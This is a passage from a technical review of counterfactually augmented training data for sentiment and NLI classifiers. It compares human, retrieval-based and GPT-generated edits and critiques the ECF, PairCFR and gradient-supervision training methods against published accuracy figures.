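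ChatGPT changed about 12 tokens per sexism edit, compared with two or three for people, but its edits weren't clearly more varied. Like the human editors, it mostly removed gendered words to make a post non-sexist, and it removed identity terms from hateful posts more often than they did. Sen and colleagues warn that removing such words strengthens their link to the harmful label. The mixed edits for sexism are better evidence that variety helps, because they did best even though many were mislabelled. But the same mixture didn't beat human edits for hate speech, where more of the automatic edits were mislabelled.

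*SALAD* is more recent and, more importantly, includes a control that the earlier studies lack. The researchers trained RoBERTa-large on the 1,707 original film reviews, either alone or with one additional version of each. Some additional versions were edited to flip the label, while others kept the label and only paraphrased the review or randomly changed its words.

| Added to the original reviews | Yelp | Food reviews | SST-2 | Tweets | Average |
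|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.9% | 95.2% | 79.4% | 73.0% | 85.6% |
| Human edits | 92.2% | 94.3% | 88.7% | 80.7% | 88.9% |
| CORE edits | 89.7% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| GPT paraphrases | 95.3% | 94.2% | 90.2% | 78.7% | 89.6% |
| Random word changes | 95.3% | 95.4% | 89.7% | 81.2% | 90.4% |

Randomly swapping, inserting or deleting words, or replacing them with synonyms, gives the best average accuracy, even though these changes ignore what decides the label. If they raise accuracy on SST-2 by ten points, the similar gains from human and CORE edits don't show that the model learned more causal features. The model may only be benefiting from a second version of each review, or from the extra training on twice as much text. Edits by a GPT model with a simple prompt averaged 89.6%, the same as the paraphrases.

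In the comparison between CORE and human edits, edits now make up half of the training data. The linear model predicts the most neglect at this proportion, so broader edits should have their greatest advantage here. CORE beats human edits by six points on tweets and by a point and a half on SST-2, but it loses by more than two points on Yelp and by one on food reviews. As in the original study, its advantage is on short texts. If that advantage came from better coverage of opinions, it should have appeared on Yelp as well.

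*SALAD* also counted the words in each set of edits that did not appear in the original reviews. Human editors introduced 1,392 and the GPT model 1,490, while CORE, despite its 8 million sentences, introduced 498. Retrieval may mostly supply common words of praise and criticism. The paper's measures of how closely CORE's edits match their originals are less reliable, because some of the pairs may be misaligned. The paper's example of a CORE edit belongs to a different review and appears word for word as a worked example in CORE's prompt.

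The GPT edits show the word-by-word reversal that worries critics of language-model editors. A reviewer had called a film "long, boring, blasphemous" and had never been so glad to see the ending credits. The human editor kept "long" and "never" but called the film fascinating and soulful, and made the reviewer sad to see it end. The GPT model changed "long" to "short", "never" to "always" and "ending" to "beginning". The last change makes little sense, and in training it would link an irrelevant word to the positive label. The prompt probably encouraged word-by-word reversal by listing individual words for the model to alter.

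In NLI, more varied edits did worse than human edits. On the harder parts of MultiNLI, RoBERTa-large averaged 73.6% with no added examples and 71.6% with human edits. It averaged 68.0% with edits from *DISCO*, which reports more varied edits than people make, and 62.8% with edits from CORE. With paraphrases, it averaged 74.0%.

This doesn't prove that variety is harmful, because the sets also differ in their labels. CORE's NLI edits never use the neutral label, and with them the model scored only 64.7% on ordinary SNLI pairs, about what a model would score if it handled the other two labels well and almost never chose neutral. About two fifths of CORE's labels are also wrong. Human edits have neither problem but still lowered accuracy, so the result doesn't support using label-flipping edits of any kind for this task.

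Other work helps explain why language models have trouble producing edits that are varied, correct and small at once. *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found the models promising for most tasks but limited on relation extraction, where the label is the relationship between two entities in a text. The models' own ability at the task limited their edits, as did a built-in bias in what they selected. *iFlip* (2026) introduces a method that improves edits over several rounds of feedback. It strikes a better balance than earlier methods, but flipping more labels still required more changes to the text.

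No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have sorted a current model's edits by the causal features they change. The comparisons above used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and models of similar strength, and many of their failures were simple mistakes that a stronger model might avoid. Fewer wrong labels would make the edits easier to compare with human ones, but a model could flip every label correctly and still make the same kind of edit each time, such as changing the verb.

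## Training methods meant to recover the unedited features

Changing how a model trains takes less work than collecting more varied edits, because it reuses existing pairs. Two groups have designed training methods to stop models from neglecting unedited causal features, and both report better out-of-domain accuracy. But ordinary regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, can also raise out-of-domain accuracy, regardless of which features the model uses.

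### ECF

Fan and colleagues named their method ECF, for extracting more complete causal features. It adds two penalties to the usual prediction loss:

loss = prediction loss + α · invariance penalty + β · pair penalty

The invariance penalty comes from invariant risk minimization, a general method for finding features that predict the label in the same way across several sets of data. Here the seeds are one set and the edited versions are the other. The penalty is

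Σ (d*R*/dω)², taken at ω = 1

where *R* is the model's average loss on one set after multiplying all its outputs by ω, and the sum runs over the two sets. If slightly larger or smaller outputs would reduce the loss on either set, the derivative isn't zero and the penalty rises. For example, a model that relies on "horror" will be too confident on the edited reviews, where the word points to the wrong label.

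The pair penalty is meant to keep the shortcuts alike within a pair. Nobody can locate the shortcuts inside a neural network, so Fan and colleagues split the model's representation of a text into a part that determines the prediction and a part that has no effect on it. They use the second part as a stand-in for the shortcuts and penalize the squared distance between the seed's version of it and the edited text's.

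The table gives average out-of-domain accuracy without and with ECF. The sentiment models were tested on SST-2, Amazon and Yelp, and the NLI models on MultiNLI.

| Training data | Bi-LSTM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-edited reviews | 70.6% → 74.3% | 88.4% → 90.1% | 91.6% → 93.0% |
| Automatically edited reviews, first set | 59.0% → 60.0% | 81.2% → 84.4% | 81.6% → 87.5% |
| Automatically edited reviews, second set | 61.9% → 64.0% | 86.8% → 87.8% | 83.8% → 88.8% |
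| Human-edited SNLI | 34.7% → 36.2% | 63.5% → 64.7% | 71.0% → 72.7% |

The gains range from 1.0 to 5.9 points, but their pattern doesn't fit the explanation very well. Fan and colleagues expect edits to miss more causal features in NLI than in sentiment, so ECF should help most on NLI. But the gains there are only 1.2 to 1.7 points, and the Bi-LSTM is barely above chance with or without ECF.

The two largest gains are for RoBERTa trained on automatically edited reviews. The automatic edits had lowered its score considerably from the 90.3% it reached when trained on the seed reviews alone. ECF recovered more than two thirds of that loss, but RoBERTa still did better without the edits.

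Some of the smaller gains are also uncertain. With ECF, BERT scored 90.1% on human-edited reviews in both the earlier conference paper and the longer version. Without ECF, it scored 89.0% in the conference paper and 88.4% in the longer version, so the gain grew from 1.1 to 1.7 points because the baseline changed. Fan and colleagues also tested the effect of removing each penalty in turn when training on the human-edited reviews. They report that accuracy fell significantly in most cases, which suggests that both penalties contribute, but they didn't run this ablation on NLI.

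### What the two penalties can distinguish

An unedited causal feature agrees with the label in the seeds and disagrees with it in the edits, so it counts as a shortcut under invariant risk minimization. The invariance penalty therefore favours the edited features, which the model already overuses.

In the linear model, least squares on equal numbers of seeds and partial edits gives weight only to the edited features. By this reference's own calculation, that classifier already has an invariance penalty of zero when the loss is squared error, so adding the penalty does not change it. A neural network trained on a few thousand examples does not reach this ideal solution, and the penalty may help it in other ways, such as by discouraging overconfidence.

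The pair penalty has a similar problem. Fan and colleagues chose their stand-in because shortcuts have little effect on the predictions of a model trained on CAD. But they also say that neglected causal features have little effect, so the stand-in would include both. The penalty could still help when an edit accidentally changes a shortcut, because it makes that difference harder for the model to use.

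The most direct evidence for recovery is a set of five SST-2 sentences with complicated structure. One describes a film as predictable but with style and even some depth. RoBERTa labelled it positive with 99% confidence when trained on the original data, negative with 52% confidence when trained on CAD, and positive with 78% confidence when trained with ECF. The model trained with ECF labelled all five sentences correctly, though always with less confidence than the model trained on the original data.

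Fan and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often this happens. Four of the five are positive sentences that the CAD-trained model labeled negative, which was also its more common mistake overall. A general bias towards "negative" could explain such errors even if the model handled sentence structure as well as before.

### PairCFR

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, combine the usual cross-entropy loss with a contrastive loss, which draws the representations of same-label examples together and pushes those of different-label examples apart:

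loss = λ · contrastive loss + (1 − λ) · cross-entropy loss

For an example *i* and another example *p* with the same label, the contrastive loss is

−log [ exp(*s*ᵢₚ/τ) / (exp(*s*ᵢₚ/τ) + Σₙ exp(*s*ᵢₙ/τ)) ]

averaged over the choices of *p*. Here *s* is the cosine similarity between two representations, *n* runs over the examples in the batch with a different label, and τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar of them. Qiu and colleagues put each seed in the same batch as its edited versions, so those versions are always among the examples to push away.

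Qiu and colleagues argue that training with cross-entropy alone encourages a model to neglect unedited features, because giving them more weight doesn't help separate a seed from its edited version. The contrastive loss also compares the seed with unrelated examples that differ from it in those features, which they say makes the model use them too. Their proof shows that the gradient of the contrastive loss involves every feature of both examples.

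That doesn't show that the unedited features gain useful weight. The gradient of cross-entropy also involves every feature, until the contributions from the two versions cancel. They also cancel here if the batch consists of complete pairs with one edit per seed, as in the film reviews. Each unrelated pair then supplies one example with the seed's label and one with the opposite label. Both contain the same unedited text, so that text doesn't distinguish which of the two to move closer. The argument applies equally to shortcuts, because "horror" is as much an unedited feature as a complaint about the plot.

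A contrastive loss also does not guarantee that a model will keep the unedited causal features, because in an equal mix of seeds and edits they are unrelated to the label. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) examined features unrelated to the class label, such as whether an animal is fluffy when the task is to tell dogs from cats. In its linear analysis of a related contrastive loss, some of the best solutions kept such a feature, but the one with the smallest weights dropped it entirely. In experiments, models learned the feature early in training and later lost it.

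### Gains without edits

Qiu and colleagues compared PairCFR with other methods, using the same number of training examples for each. The sentiment figures below are averages over four outside sources. The NLI figures are averages over two MultiNLI sets and three stress tests (negation, spelling errors and word overlap). The contrastive method in the second row makes extra examples with the same label by translating texts into another language and back (back-translation).

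| Training | Sentiment, BERT | Sentiment, RoBERTa | NLI, BERT | NLI, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited data, ordinary loss | 85.4% | 87.1% | 52.4% | 64.7% |
| Unedited data, contrastive loss | 85.8% | 89.3% | 52.4% | 65.9% |
| CAD, ordinary loss | 86.3% | 87.6% | 52.7% | 63.8% |
| CAD, gradient supervision | 86.6% | 88.1% | 54.2% | 65.1% |
| CAD, ECF | 86.3% | 89.0% | 54.8% | 64.7% |
| CAD, PairCFR | 87.7% | 89.9% | 55.6% | 66.8% |

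PairCFR has the best average in every column. For RoBERTa on sentiment, it gains 2.2 points over ordinary training on CAD. But contrastive training also gains 2.1 points on unedited data, where no edits could have made the model neglect features. Most of the sentiment gain could therefore be a general benefit of contrastive training.

The NLI results are more favourable to PairCFR. It gains about three points over ordinary training on CAD with both models, whereas the contrastive method on unedited data gains nothing for BERT and 1.3 points for RoBERTa. For RoBERTa, though, nearly two thirds of PairCFR's gain comes from the negation stress test, where accuracy rose from 45.8% to 55.2%. That test measures sensitivity to misleading words rather than use of neglected features. On MultiNLI itself, PairCFR gains 1.4 to 1.9 points across the two models.

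The ablations suggest that much of RoBERTa's NLI gain came from how Qiu and colleagues arranged the batches. Putting each seed in the same batch as its edits, with only the ordinary loss, raised average accuracy from 63.8% to 66.0%. The model saw the same examples with the same labels, so the improvement didn't come from new information about causal features. With T5, the same change lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

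Two other checks give mixed support to the idea that varied comparisons make a model use more features. Accuracy rose with batch size up to a point, as the idea predicts, but contrastive methods often benefit from larger batches for other reasons. Leaving neutral examples out of the contrastive loss also raised BERT's NLI average from 53.9% to 55.6%. Qiu and colleagues describe neutral examples as especially diverse, so removing them should have lowered the average if variety helps. They explain the gain by suggesting that neutral pairs have no common pattern for the model to learn.

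ECF's results were also less consistent in this comparison than in its original paper. ECF improved RoBERTa on both tasks and BERT on NLI, but not BERT on sentiment. With a smaller sentence-embedding model, it lowered the NLI average from 51.6% to 47.6%. Qiu and colleagues may not have tuned ECF as carefully as its designers did.

### A method that favours the edited features

Gradient supervision provides a useful contrast because it should make neglect worse. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, take the difference between the representations of a seed and its edited version. They then train the model so that its output changes fastest in that direction, using the penalty

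1 − cos(*g*, *x*′ − *x*)

where *g* is the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input, *x* is the seed and *x*′ is the edited version. In a linear model, *g* is the list of weights and the edit changes only the edited features. Reducing the penalty to zero would give every other feature a weight of zero.

This method improved on ordinary CAD training in all four columns of the table, by 0.3 to 1.5 points, although it should have done harm if neglect of unedited features were the main cause of poor out-of-domain accuracy. For NLI with RoBERTa, it did slightly better than ECF, but with T5 it did worse than ordinary training. Methods with opposite aims can produce similar gains, so we can't conclude from a gain alone that a model recovered unedited features.

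*Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning* (Yang, Hwang and So, 2024) also reports better NLI results from contrastive training on generated pairs. The researchers tested on human-edited pairs and general NLI datasets, which leaves the same ambiguity.

Neither the ECF papers nor *PairCFR* reports testing models on edit types absent from training or measuring how much they rely on unedited words. The single-type SNLI sets that Joshi and He used would suit the first test. If a method recovers neglected features, it should help more on unaligned edits than on aligned ones, and more after training on CAD than after training on unedited text. A general regularizer should help about equally in each case. A separate test for shortcuts would also be necessary, because a method that restores all the unedited features would restore shortcuts along with useful features.

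### Where the missing information could come from

As in the linear model, edited pairs alone can't distinguish an unedited causal feature from a shortcut. ECF and PairCFR use these same pairs, so if they favour the causal feature, that must come from pretraining or from how the network learns.

Fan and colleagues recognize part of this when they say that the original data contains information missing from the edits. Ordinary SNLI examples can teach a model to check numbers, but they also bring back shortcuts such as relying on the word "nobody". Separating the useful features from the shortcuts requires additional data, such as edits that change the neglected feature or examples from a source where the shortcut fails.

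Román Jaimes uses far more original data than the seeds. He first trains ELECTRA-Small on all of SNLI, then fine-tunes it for three rounds on 14,631 seeds, their edited versions and 29,262 ordinary pairs, so edits make up a quarter of the data. He draws a new random sample of ordinary pairs each round to stop the model from forgetting what it had learned. This seems to work, since accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%. The share of test pairs for which the model labelled both versions correctly rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. However, the same procedure generated the training and test edits, so the result doesn't show whether the model learned about features that the edits leave alone.

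A recent method for images, from *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), targets unused evidence more directly. It finds the parts of an image whose removal would change the model's answer, obscures them, and trains the model on the result with the correct label. A model that recognizes swans only by their heads then has to learn to use the neck or wings. With CLIP, a pretrained image model, this raised accuracy by 5.7 points on ImageNet and by 18.0 points on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of the same objects.

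The equivalent for film reviews would be to remove the edited words and keep the original label, as long as enough opinions remain to justify it. But the remaining text would also include shortcuts, just as pictures of swans usually include water. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT only on reviews with the edited spans deleted, the model learned nothing detectable. The method would be harder to use in NLI, where removing the only false claim from a hypothesis can make the hypothesis true.

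### Errors in choosing what to edit

Plyler and Chi update both the edits and the model in repeated rounds. A selector model picks the one sentence in each review that best predicts the label. A program then replaces that sentence with one selected from a review with the opposite label, and trains a new selector on both the original and edited reviews. The new selector picks the sentences for the next round.

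This can correct the mistake of editing a shortcut, such as a remark about taste when the label concerns smell. In their simplified analysis, the error rate falls with each round if it starts below a certain threshold. If it starts above the threshold, it rises until the program consistently edits the wrong feature.

They measured precision, the share of selected sentences that human annotators had also marked as relevant. The figures are averages of three runs.

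| Aspect of the review | No edits | One round | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 47.5% | 62.9% | 66.6% |
| Beer: smell | 56.0% | 77.8% | 93.6% |
| Beer: palatability | 23.1% | 24.7% | 37.6% |
| Hotel: location | 71.0% | 84.7% | 88.0% |
| Hotel: service | 66.8% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 55.8% | 53.9% | 56.0% |

Smell and location improved clearly. The final results for palatability and cleanliness varied too much between runs (standard deviations of 21 and 17 points) for their averages to be very informative.

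A program with high precision edits mostly relevant sentences, but it can leave other relevant sentences unedited. If a review has two sentences praising the smell and the program replaces only one, precision can be 100% while the other sentence appears under both labels. Repeating the process makes the program less likely to edit a shortcut, but when it selects only one sentence per review, the edits can still miss other causal features.
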